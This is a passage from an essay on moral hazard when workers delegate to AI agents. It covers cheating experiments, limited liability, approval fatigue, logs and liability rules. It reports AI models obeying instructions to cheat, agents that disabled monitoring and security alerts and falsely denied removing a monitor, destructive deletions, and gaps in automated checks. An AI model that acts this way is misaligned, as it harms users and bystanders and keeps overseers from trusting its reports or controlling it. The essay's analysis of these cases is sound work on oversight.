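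The researchers supplied the money in every condition, and participants who cheated faced no penalty. Participants bore none of the loss whether they typed the numbers or turned the dial, so moral hazard can't explain the drop from 95% to 15%.

The team then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human delegate and once for an AI model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that people asked the AI to cheat more. Human and AI delegates differed more in whether they obeyed. Another 975 people acted as delegates and earned more if they did what the writer of the instructions intended.

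The researchers repeated this with a tax task, in which people earned money and owed the Red Cross 35% of what they declared. Across the two tasks, human delegates carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. In the tax task, people also asked an AI to cheat slightly more than they asked a human to. On average, they wanted the AI to declare 83% of their income and a human delegate to declare 85%.

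These models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All are now old, and current models may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's own instruction reduced cheating the most, but the researchers note that someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

In an office, an employee might tell an AI agent to get as much money back as possible from a business trip. She hasn't asked for a false claim, but she may not look closely at how the agent classified a dinner with friends. A junior colleague given the same instruction might have asked her whether the dinner was a business expense.

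In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman found that some people will even go to extra trouble to involve an AI in a selfish choice. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, although this took much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave significantly less. In a comparison group, an ordinary computer program did the same job, so the researchers could separate the effect of AI from that of software in general. People who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid. But participants decided for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, so the difference in giving could partly reflect differences between those who chose it and those who didn't.

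Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. In one, people bargained more fairly through a program they had set up in advance. In another, participants risked losing their own money if their group missed a shared target, and groups succeeded more often when programs played for them. The people reporting die rolls didn't face that risk, which may partly explain the different result.

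### When the AI is usually right

A billing clerk with a more reliable AI agent should check its work less, even if he bears the whole loss from its mistakes. People take too little care only if they reduce their checking by more than the agent's record justifies.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, suggests that people can take less care when an AI helps them (HBS AI Institute revisits the paper in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*). In a field experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. The AI was far weaker than today's, so the result is useful mainly as evidence of how people respond to an AI's quality.

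The lower accuracy is surprising because, in the simple model of the billing clerk, a better AI agent reduces checking but never raises the risk of an accident. Dell'Acqua's recruiters therefore seem to have relaxed too much. Another possible explanation is that better AI can worsen a worker's results even if the worker makes no errors of judgment, as in the model by Huang and colleagues.

Claude Code users seem to have gradually come to trust it more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's usage study from early 2026, found that the longest stretches Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was steady and didn't jump with each new model, so better models probably weren't the only cause.

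Making people nervous about relying on AI can reduce accuracy too. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), some workers knew that a human resources specialist would see how often they followed an AI's recommendations. These workers followed the recommendations 14% less often than workers whose reliance stayed private, and they got more answers wrong. The experiment did not change who paid for a wrong answer, but an employer that punishes workers for an AI agent's mistakes might get a similar result, and people might avoid the agent even where it does the job better than they do.

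### The experiment that would test moral hazard

None of these experiments with AI varied only who pays for a mistake. They provide decent evidence that labels and instructions can change behavior and that attention fades, but almost none on whether people check an AI agent less because someone else bears the loss. The economic theory makes that likely, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

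A laboratory test would be fairly cheap. Suppose each participant starts with $20 and uses an AI agent to clean a customer list. In half the sessions, the agent proposes a harmful deletion, which causes $20 of damage if the participant lets it through. The researchers randomly set the share of the damage that the participant pays, and a stranger in the study pays the rest. Participants can stop checking at any time and earn 40 cents a minute on an easy task instead. If each minute of checking removes about 39% of the remaining risk, the table shows how people who care only about their own money should behave.

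| Participant's share of the loss | Minutes of checking | Chance that the deletion goes through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.1 | 4% |
| 50% | 3.7 | 8% |
| 25% | 2.3 | 16% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 40% |
| 0% | 0 | 50% |

If real participants checked for about as long in every row, moral hazard would not be the main problem, at least with stakes this small. If those who paid nothing still checked for three minutes, pride or concern for the stranger would motivate much of the care that is attributed to money in the model. The researchers could also have the university pay the rest of the loss in some sessions, to see whether people are less careful with an institution's money than with a stranger's.

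The same experiment could separate the other two causes. Within each row, the researchers could call the agent a tool for half the participants and an employee for the rest. Both halves would pay the same share of the loss, so any difference would come from how responsible people felt. The researchers could also tell some participants, truthfully, that the agent proposes a harmful deletion in only 10% of sessions. Someone who bears the whole loss should then cut their checking from 5.1 minutes to about 1.8, and someone who stopped checking would be trusting the agent too much. A final group could check a human assistant's proposals, to show whether people delegate differently to an AI than to a person.

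A $20 loss can't reproduce the fear of losing a job, so a large employer would have to run a second version of the experiment. It could randomly choose some teams to pay for fixing their AI agents' mistakes from their own budgets, while a central budget paid for the other teams. It could then add fake errors to the approval requests and block them from taking effect. The employer would need to count how many of these errors each team approved rather than rely on the mistakes teams report, because a team that pays for its mistakes has a reason to hide them.

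## How far the comparison with limited liability holds

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Someone who buys $100 of stock in a company that later poisons a river can lose only the $100. The loss to a worker who delegates to an AI agent is also limited, usually to the job and perhaps some savings. No experiment yet shows how much less carefully people check an agent when someone else pays for its mistakes. But economists have studied a similar question about companies for decades, and because both kinds of loss are limited, their research on shareholders may help predict what workers will do.

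### Two projects and one cap

Suppose an owner puts $100,000 into a company that has no other assets and no insurance. The company can take on one of two projects. The safe one is certain to earn $20,000. The risky one has a 95% chance of earning $40,000 and a 5% chance of earning nothing and causing $1 million of harm to strangers, who sue and win.

| Project | Owner's expected gain | Strangers' expected unpaid loss | Expected gain for everyone |
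|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Risky | $33,000 | $45,000 | −$12,000 |

The owner prefers the risky project because an accident costs him only his $100,000, and the strangers bear the other $900,000. If he owed the full $1 million and could pay it, he would lose $12,000 on average on the risky project and would choose the safe one. He would also choose the safe one under limited liability if he had more than $360,000 of his own money in the company. As with the billing clerk's share of the loss, a cap on what the owner can lose does little harm if it is high enough.

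### Why the law keeps the cap

*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) gives the standard economic defense of limited liability. Without it, each share would put an investor's house at risk, so people would own shares in fewer companies and spend more effort watching each one. They would also have to watch each other, because if a rich shareholder sold to a poor one, the rest would be more likely to end up covering the company's debts. The same share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, which would make shares hard to trade. Managers would also turn down worthwhile projects that had some chance of ruining the investors.

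Easterbrook and Fischel also distinguish between people who choose to deal with a company and people who don't. A bank that lends to a thinly funded company can charge more interest or make the owner guarantee the loan personally, so the owner pays for the risk in advance. Someone whose well the company pollutes never had a chance to bargain. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that this is a real problem, but think it is smaller than critics claim, partly because managers whose careers depend on the company have a reason to insure it. Abolishing limited liability wouldn't end the problem, since anyone with too little money to pay for an accident has the same incentive to take too much risk.

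In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) propose keeping limited liability for claims by lenders and suppliers but ending it for claims by accident victims. If a company couldn't pay a victim, each shareholder would owe part of the remainder in proportion to their holding. They argue that limited liability leads owners to spend too little on precautions and attracts too much investment to dangerous industries. An owner can leave even less for victims by funding the company with loans, or by closing it before a slow-acting harm appears. Some small companies would fail if their owners had to insure fully or risk their own money. Hansmann and Kraakman see this as an advantage, because the victims of such companies are in effect subsidizing them.

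Defenders of limited liability sometimes question whether many victims go unpaid. An underwriter at the insurer Aetna told Hansmann and Kraakman that only about 100 claims a year used up the full cover on its roughly 350,000 standard business policies. That suggests unpaid victims are uncommon, but the count leaves out people who settled for less because they knew there was little money beyond the policy. Both pairs of scholars thought data was needed to determine the size of the problem, but little was available in 1985 and 1991.

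### What happened when the cap moved

A 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, later provided a good test. Federal law lets the government make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before the decision, if a subsidiary (a company that another company, the parent, controls) couldn't pay, courts in some parts of the country held the parent liable whenever it exercised control or merely had the power to, while courts elsewhere protected parents much more. *Bestfoods* extended the stronger protection to the whole country, so the law changed in about half of the country and stayed much the same in the rest.

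Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries' plants in the two areas from 1994 to 2003, using the emissions that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covers 6,953 parent companies. They also compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, so that a bad year for one company or chemical wouldn't distort the result.

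In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to other plants. They did not produce more or hire more people, but they became 15% to 17% less likely to reduce pollution by changing the production process, such as by modifying equipment. They kept up cheaper measures such as better record keeping, so an inspector who looked only at the paperwork might have missed the change.

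Two further results make limited liability a convincing explanation for the increase in pollution. Plants without a parent company, which gained nothing from the ruling, did not pollute more. The increase was also concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, which were most likely to leave a bill that the parent could now avoid. The effect is modest, but the ruling changed the law only modestly, since other environmental rules still applied and courts could still make a parent pay if it had abused the corporate form or run the plant itself.

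*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) is closer to the delegating worker's position because it concerns what individual bankers could lose. Laws in nineteenth-century New England protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after such a law had less family wealth at stake if his bank failed than one who had married before it. Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had married after a law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873.

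Age doesn't easily explain why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability the laws had reduced most, though bankers who married later were probably younger, and younger men may take more risks. The extra risk also had no obvious benefit for the area, since Koudijs and colleagues found no sign that companies invested more in counties where bankers had less to lose.

### The shareholder and the worker compared

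Both studies suggest that people who decide on risks change their behavior when the law reduces how much they can lose. Whether a worker who delegates to an AI agent would do the same depends on how similar the worker's position is to theirs.

| | Shareholder | Delegating worker |
|---|---|---|
| Most they can lose | The investment | The job, a bonus, some reputation and any savings a court could reach |
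| What they gain | A share of all profits | Saved time, and sometimes a bonus |
| What sets the cap | The law, and how much they choose to invest | The worker's wealth, the job market and the employer's habits |
| Who can charge for the risk | Lenders and suppliers, but not strangers | The employer, but not strangers and rarely coworkers |
| Who watches | Directors, lenders and large investors | A manager who can give orders |

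Employees and shareholders differ most in what they gain from taking risks. In the two-project example, the owner gambled because success would double his profit. An employee on a fixed salary usually gets nothing extra when a big risk with the company's money succeeds, so she is more likely to save time by skimping on checking than to look for a dangerous project. Bonuses can change this. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution came from companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile. A salesperson on commission whose AI agent sends 50,000 discount offers overnight has much the same reason to gamble as a shareholder.

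The cap on a worker's liability also differs from a shareholder's in its origin. It exists because employees mostly have too little money to pay for their mistakes and employers rarely ask them to, not because a legislature decided to protect them. This was already true of a clerk who paid the wrong supplier in 1980, so AI agents didn't create the cap, and there is no single rule to repeal.

A shareholder can lower the cap on purpose by taking money out of the company. A worker has less control, but the cap falls when other employers want to hire her, because she then loses less if she is fired. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk*, measured bankers' job prospects by how much hiring there was at other institutions where they had connections through coworkers. When prospects improved by one standard deviation, a bank's lending to borrowers with weak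 credit ratings grew 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points faster. The banks did not detectably charge more for the extra risk. This is the best evidence here that fear of dismissal restrains employees, although bankers often have bonuses and choose risks more directly than most office workers do.

An employer, like a bank lending to a risky company, can protect itself by setting terms. It can set the worker's pay, restrict what the worker's AI agent can access, or refuse to allow an agent, but these protections depend on its knowing about the agent. A coordinator who secretly connects a banned tool is like a borrower who hides the riskiest part of the business, and courts sometimes hold owners personally liable when they mislead a creditor in that way. Strangers can't negotiate terms in either case. The neighbor with the soaked floor couldn't negotiate with the heating company about its AI agents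 or how much capital it held.

A small shareholder in a large company rarely influences its decisions, and limited liability makes it reasonable not to try. The worker makes the risky decision herself, so she is more like the owner-manager of a small company, for whom Easterbrook and Fischel think the incentive to take too much risk is much stronger. Unlike an owner-manager, though, she has a boss who can ask to see her work at any time. A firm can use that authority to get more checking without increasing her liability.

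### What an AI agent adds to an old problem

If a worker's losses were already capped before AI agents, agents matter mainly because they change the amount of harm beyond that cap. The firm can still fire a worker only once, but she can now cause many more actions than before.

Suppose each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and dismissal would cost the worker $10,000. For simplicity, assume the firm dismisses her at the end of any month with at least one accident.

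| Actions a month | Expected loss to everyone | Chance of dismissal | Worker's expected loss | Worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (by hand) | $500 | 1% | $100 | 20% |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | 63% | $6,321 | 13% |
| 100,000 | $500,000 | Over 99.9% | $10,000 | 2% |

The last row is worse than a 2% share suggests. The worker will almost certainly lose her job that month, so halving the risk of each action would save $250,000 but barely improve her chance of keeping it. In practice, she or her manager would probably stop using an agent that failed so often. The risk is greater when the errors stay hidden, as they did for three weeks at the heating company.

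A single mistake can also cause a larger loss when an employee uses an AI agent. An employee who misreads the refund policy while issuing refunds by hand might overpay 40 customers by $50 each, a total of $2,000, before a colleague notices. An AI agent that misreads the same policy might overpay 20,000 customers by the same amount in one morning. The loss is then $1 million, but being fired costs the employee no more than it would have after the $2,000 mistake.

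Care may also be harder to observe. Spinellis (*Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, 2026) points out that managers have learned to recognize evasion and inexperience in people, but not invented evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise. A polished report is no longer good evidence that anyone spent time on it. Kolt worries that monitoring may fail altogether when agents act very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret.

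A good counterargument is that a firm might observe its workers' care better than it did before if it keeps and reads records of what their AI agents do. Software can record every step an agent takes, which few employers could ever do with a person, and how long an approval request stayed open. However, these records can't prove that a worker read what she approved.

### One trader and a 230-year-old bank

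One employee, without using AI, caused the collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank, in February 1995. Nick Leeson worked for the bank's Singapore subsidiary, trading futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. For more than two years he made unauthorized trades and hid the losses. These came to £827 million by February 27, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, and reached £927 million after the bank's administrators closed his positions. A quarter of the losses arose on a single day.

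Leeson suffered heavily by any ordinary standard. He lost his career, and a Singapore court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. But even if he would have paid £5 million to avoid both, that is only 0.6% of the £827 million that Barings lost.

Leeson's case also shows how a cap can make someone more reckless after the first loss. Once he had hidden enough to end his career, further losses could hardly make his position worse, while a lucky recovery might have saved him. The owner of a nearly bankrupt company has the same reason to gamble. An honest office worker can face the same incentive on a smaller scale. Suppose the marketing coordinator expects to be fired if she reports the missing households, although an early repair would cost the company only $2,000. If she asks the AI agent to fix the database instead, there is a 30% chance that nobody finds out and a 70% chance of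 $50,000 in further damage. Asking the agent would cost the company $35,000 on average, but it is the only option that might save her job.

Leeson could hide his losses because he effectively controlled both the trading and the back office that was supposed to record and check it. An AI agent working through one employee's account can have similar control if it makes changes and also reports that they went well. This is dangerous even if the agent is honest, since the misunderstanding that led to a wrong change can also lead to a wrong report.

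The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), did not blame only the trader, Leeson. Lord Eatwell, opening a debate on it in the House of Lords (1995), said the causes it listed included "a total management failure at Barings" as well as Leeson's concealed trading. IMD's *The collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), a business school case, adds another cause, a pay culture that encouraged risk taking. However, *'The Old Lady and the Alchemist' or 'The Collapse of Barings'*, a journal article, accuses the inquiry of sparing the Bank of England by blaming Leeson and one of the Bank's own managers.

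Barings is an extreme precedent because Leeson lied for years and futures let him risk far more money than he held. Few office workers have access to anything that could lose more than their firm is worth. The useful comparison is with how Barings managed him. It gave one person wide powers, paid him for apparent success and didn't check how he achieved it, and a firm can do the same with an honest employee and an AI agent.

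Barings' losses also arose in a subsidiary, as the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes. In principle, that should have limited what the parent could lose. It didn't, because the parent in London had been sending the Singapore subsidiary hundreds of millions of pounds to support the trades, and a subsidiary protects its parent only if the parent is willing to let it fail.

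### Putting the AI agents in a company of their own

A firm could use limited liability directly by moving its AI agents into a subsidiary with very little money. The same legal rule that protects any shareholder would then cap the firm's liability.

Suppose the heating company has $5 million in assets, and its AI agents create a 1% chance each year of a leak that would cause customers and strangers $5 million in harm. Better backups and a second reviewer would cost $20,000 a year and halve the risk. If the company runs the agents itself and would be liable for the leak, these precautions reduce its expected liability by $25,000 a year, so it pays for them. Now suppose it moves the agents to a subsidiary with $50,000 in assets. If the legal separation holds, the same precautions save only $250 a year, so the company drops them, leaving victims with an expected unpaid loss of $49,500 a year.

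Easterbrook and Fischel describe how a parent company could take the profit if its subsidiary does well, and start another with the same managers if it fails. Because those managers keep their jobs at the parent, they may not mind the failure much, and so they have less reason to buy insurance.

Other industries have used subsidiaries in this way. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous waste companies publicly acknowledged creating subsidiaries to avoid liability. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research by Lee and Bansal on 7,400 businesses belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups. Parent companies generally didn't have to pay for their subsidiaries' environmental damage, and the subsidiaries often couldn't afford to. No comparable count exists for AI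 agents, so it isn't known whether firms are using them to avoid liability.

The subsidiary would often fail to protect an ordinary office. The heating company would still owe its customers the boiler visits it sold them. It would also remain liable for the coordinator's carelessness if she stayed on its payroll and gave the AI agent its instructions. The subsidiary protects the company best when the agents run with little supervision and harm strangers, which is also when the victims are least likely to find a careless employee to blame.

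Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", making the owners pay a company's debts. They do this more readily for accident victims than for lenders, and more readily against a parent company than against individual shareholders. Victims often argue that the parent gave the subsidiary too little money, but a study that Akey and Appel cite found that this argument rarely, if ever, succeeds by itself. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent that directly runs a polluting plant is itself liable for the pollution. A court might reason similarly about a parent whose staff direct a subsidiary's AI agents every day, but it wouldn't have to, because *Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute.

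Easterbrook and Fischel use taxis to illustrate a drawback of making every parent company liable for all its subsidiaries. If a large taxi firm had to answer for all its cabs with all its assets, while a driver who owned one cab risked only that cab, customers might end up riding with firms that carry less insurance. Similarly, strict rules for large firms could shift work to contractors who use AI agents and have no savings.

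Delaware, where many large American companies are legally based, is considering a type of company run by an AI agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" that could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its single owner, a person or another company, would not owe the company's debts unless the owner had underfunded it or used it for fraud or a willful violation of law. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is a test. The trial would last 30 months, and officials could shut a company down. Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so both want it to succeed.

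Their main argument is that AI agents will do business anyway, and that a registered company gives victims someone to sue. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) discusses agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person or institution, perhaps because the creator has died or a shell company formally controls them. The argument is a serious one, because a victim would be better off with a claim against a funded Delaware company than with nobody to sue. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would likewise use limited liability to encourage people to register AI agents, and would let courts remove it from people who abuse it.

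Most office AI agents already belong to a firm that victims can sue, so moving an agent into a new company could reduce the amount victims can recover. The Delaware proposal tries to prevent this by requiring adequate funding. Someone would have to decide how much is adequate, using the same sparse accident records that make AI agents hard to insure. The required notice would help a supplier, who could ask for payment in advance, but not a stranger who has no dealings with the company before its AI agent cancels her booking.

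## Rules and controls that put the cost back on those who decide

The expected cost of an AI agent's mistakes to the person who runs it depends on the chance of an accident, the size of the loss, the chance that someone traces the loss to that person, and the share of it they then bear. A remedy that makes accidents less likely or losses smaller can help even if nobody becomes more careful. Raising the chance of being traced or the share borne helps only if the threat changes how people act.

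| Remedy | What it mainly changes | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Chance and size of accidents | IT staff who set them up, workers who wait |
| Staging and tested backups | Chance and size of accidents | The firm |
| Second person's approval | Chance of an accident | The coworker who reviews |
| Protected logs | Chance of detection | The firm |
| Named owner | Chance of detection, owner's share | The owner |
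| Charging losses to teams | Team's share | The team's budget |
| Strict liability | Firm's share of outsiders' losses | The firm, then its customers |
| Compulsory insurance or bonds | Share of a claim that the victim can collect | The firm, then its customers |
| Duty to report incidents | Chance of detection | The firm that reports |

### Permissions, staging and backups

The best official advice on controls inside a firm is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies helped to write. The agencies recommend giving each AI agent only the permissions its task needs, with credentials that expire when the task is done. Under this advice, the marketing coordinator's agent might have had a login that worked for one afternoon and could only merge duplicate customer records.

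Narrow permissions fail when people get tired of them and loosen them. The pressure to do so is steady, because IT staff and workers lose time to the restrictions every week, while the people they protect may never know they were protected. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and payments to avoid delays, and reviews that access only once. An attacker later breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments.

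A staging copy lets the AI agent make mistakes on a system no customer depends on. Anthropic calls this kind of isolation safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation. A staging copy also doesn't protect the live system if the agent can still reach it, as PocketOS's agent did with a token it found.

Backups reduce the loss but can't recall an email, so a limit on how much an AI agent can do in a day works better for messages and payments. Suppose the billing clerk's firm lets the agent send only a tenth of the statements each day, and someone spots a wrong attachment before the next batch. The loss falls from $200,000 to $20,000. The clerk still stands to lose $10,000, so he checks for 0.95 hours, as before. The combined cost of checking and expected loss falls from $657 to $117, and delegation now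 leaves the parties together $63 better off instead of $477 worse off.

The clerk may be less careful if accidents become smaller. If the firm were only half as likely to dismiss him over a $20,000 loss, he would check for 0.6 hours and the overall gain would fall to $24. That is still far better than the original arrangement, and it doesn't require him to be more careful.

The agencies go further and recommend using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out the coordinator's cleanup of a customer list, which contains names and addresses. Many firms will probably ignore this recommendation. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave more practical advice, which was to begin with low-risk uses and give agents more autonomy only as confidence in the controls grows. None of this guidance is binding, but a court could consider it when deciding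 what a reasonable firm would have done.

### Why approval requests fail

Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. It can be sensible for a worker to approve requests without reading them, even when this is bad for the firm. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and each request takes 20 seconds to read. Reading all 1,000 takes about five and a half hours, worth $333 at $60 an hour. A worker who would lose less than $333 from the accident is better off not reading, even if the accident would cost the firm $50,000.

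The firm can fix this by asking for approval less often. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, only 0.8% looked irreversible. If the firm requires approval only for those, and the harmful request is one of them, the worker has eight requests to read instead of 1,000. Reading them takes under three minutes and costs her $2.67. Each request also has to show what the action will do. A request that read "Delete 1,900 customers with prepaid plans" would have stopped the coordinator from approving it.

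Another AI model can check the routine actions. Anthropic looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with its automated check. Another model graded the sessions, and people who chose the automated check may have differed from those who didn't, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

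In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, Anthropic found that the automated check missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses the automated check for all his own coding but switches to manual review for work that touches other teams. He therefore checks most closely where mistakes would harm other people. Moral hazard predicts the opposite, though a vendor's customer story doesn't show how common his approach is. After the gym waiting list incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised people to review and approve an AI agent's actions, particularly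 where it may deal with other companies' services or other users.

For irreversible actions, a firm can require a second person's approval, as Amazon did for access to live systems. If one careful reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests, two who work independently miss only 1%. But each may rely on the other and skim. If each then misses 40%, together they miss 16%, more than one careful reviewer would. A second reviewer also adds little if both see the same uninformative request. The firm should also subtract the reviewer's time from the hours that AI saves.

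### Logs that the AI agent can't alter

If a firm asks an AI agent what it did, the agent may give a false answer. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI discovered on October 6, in which an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's connection to a monitoring tool, then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor". Three days earlier, another agent had turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to suppress the alerts. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behavior.

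Even an unintentional false report can be dangerous, because the user needs to know whether the monitor is still there. Anthropic designed its automated check to see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead the check to approve something harmful. When the engineers added the explanations and the agent's tool results, the check got worse at catching unauthorized actions.

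Better evidence comes from the system where the action took place, such as the database or mail server. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing the agent's reports with that system's records and denying the agent write access to them. A person should approve any request to delete a log. In another of their scenarios, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies also want each AI agent to have its own identity, which would distinguish the coordinator's deletions from her agent's.

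A log gives the billing clerk more reason to check only if somebody reads it, because the firm is then more likely to trace an accident to him. The agencies warn that agents' logs can be long, repetitive and loosely structured, so a firm may store them all without noticing a problem. An automatic alert when an agent deletes more than 50 customers would probably help the heating company more than a complete transcript.

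### Owners and budgets

An AI agent that runs every night can keep running after the employee who set it up has left. The agencies recommend that firms keep a register of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and have a policy that defines who owns the risk. When an agent has a named owner, coworkers know whom to call and at least one person has a reason to notice problems.

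The owner needs the power to pause the AI agent and reduce its permissions, and enough time to supervise it. Otherwise, the firm has only chosen in advance whom to blame, and the owner becomes the moral crumple zone that Elish described. A manager who benefits from the agent and controls its budget is usually a better owner than a junior employee who just has the login.

The firm can also charge losses to the team that caused them. If IT staff spend 40 hours at $60 an hour rebuilding the customer list, the firm takes $2,400 from marketing's budget. The coordinator's pay stays the same, but her manager has a reason to ask how she supervises the agent. The charge also records the cost to coworkers in the firm's accounts.

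Charging teams for losses works badly when the losses are rare and large. One $200,000 charge could wipe out a small team's budget, and teams would argue over whose mistake it was. A monthly fee based on risk may work better. In the original billing example, the fee would be $600 if the clerk checks for 0.95 hours and $30 if the firm can confirm that he checks for 2.4 hours. This would give teams a reason to check more or ask for narrower permissions before anything goes wrong. The firm would have to estimate the risks and would get some wrong, but even rough fees could discourage the most dangerous arrangements.

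### Which firm should pay an outsider

Firms choose whether to adopt internal controls, and they have less reason to do so when outsiders bear the loss. Making firms strictly liable for the harm their AI agents cause would give them more reason. Statutory vicarious liability is milder, because the victim would still have to show that the agent's conduct fell below some standard.

However, more than one company may have contributed to the harm. Kolt warns against dividing liability based only on who controlled the AI agent. Traditional agency law makes a principal less likely to be liable for a more independent agent, so an operator could reduce its liability by failing to supervise. Kolt proposes asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A court or legislature could look at who had the safety test results, who could change the agent's design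 or operation, and who had the money and technical skill to act.

In the customer list case, the coordinator could have prevented the deletion but can't pay for much. The company could have blocked bulk deletion and can pay for the neighbor's floor. The vendor could make its agent ask for confirmation before any mass deletion, which would protect all its customers at once, and it probably has the most money. The criterion therefore points to the company and the vendor, but it doesn't settle how much each should pay.

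The party that can best prevent a harm may not be able to pay for it. A two-person bookkeeping business chooses its agent's permissions but can't pay for a large leak, while the vendor can pay but doesn't see those permissions. If the vendor always pays because it is richer, the bookkeepers have little reason to be careful. It would probably work better to make whoever could most easily have prevented the harm pay first, and have others pay only what that party can't.

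Kolt also doubts that liability should be limited to foreseeable harm, because AI agents are so unpredictable. Dropping that limit would help the neighbor if nobody could have expected the deletion. But Kolt warns that if the law demanded more care from agents built for a specialized field, companies such as OpenAI and Google might decide not to build them, and smaller companies with fewer resources might build less safe ones.

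Strict liability can also deter useful delegation when the firm pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose an AI agent books emergency boiler repairs at night. Each booking prevents $100 of water damage to the customer and the neighbors, earns the company a $20 fee and creates $40 of expected harm to others. Treating the fee as a payment out of the $100 gives a net gain of $60 per booking. Under strict liability, the company loses $20 a booking, so it turns the agent off unless it can charge more. Under negligence, a careful company would not owe the $40, so it would keep the agent running.

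### Dividing responsibility in *Delegation Rights*

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether people may let an AI agent use their accounts on a platform such as a shopping site. Users and developers have less reason to invest in good agents if the platform can refuse them all, but other people may bear the risks if users have an unlimited right to delegate. They propose that platforms must admit agents that pass a certification test but may refuse the rest. They also suggest how to divide responsibility when something goes wrong.

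| Party | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Provider of the AI agent | Actions beyond what the user authorized, privacy breaches by the agent, missing logs |
| Platform | Careless login or interface security, arbitrary refusal of certified agents |
| Account holder | Fraudulent instructions, unlawful use, knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, failure to update standards after known risks |

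Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model doesn't produce a unique liability rule. They divide responsibility using a separate principle, that it should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. This principle resembles the first half of Kolt's criterion. They address the ability to pay separately, through insurance and bonds.

The division would have helped PocketOS. The provider of its AI agent would be responsible for a deletion that went beyond the task, and Railway might be responsible for an interface that allowed it without confirmation. The division would help the heating company less, because the coordinator had allowed deletions and the vendor could argue that its agent stayed within its authority. She was careless, but she didn't knowingly override a warning. The table therefore has no row that clearly covers this ordinary office accident.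 The proposal also treats the account holder as one party, while at work the employer grants the access and the employee uses it.

### Insurance, bonds and small firms

Liability does little for a victim if the firm can't pay. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk AI agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond (money set aside for claims) before certification. A legislature could require the same of firms that use the agents. A bond keeps the firm's own money at risk, so the firm has an incentive to be careful even if nobody monitors it. Insurance ties up less money but preserves that incentive only if its terms reward care.

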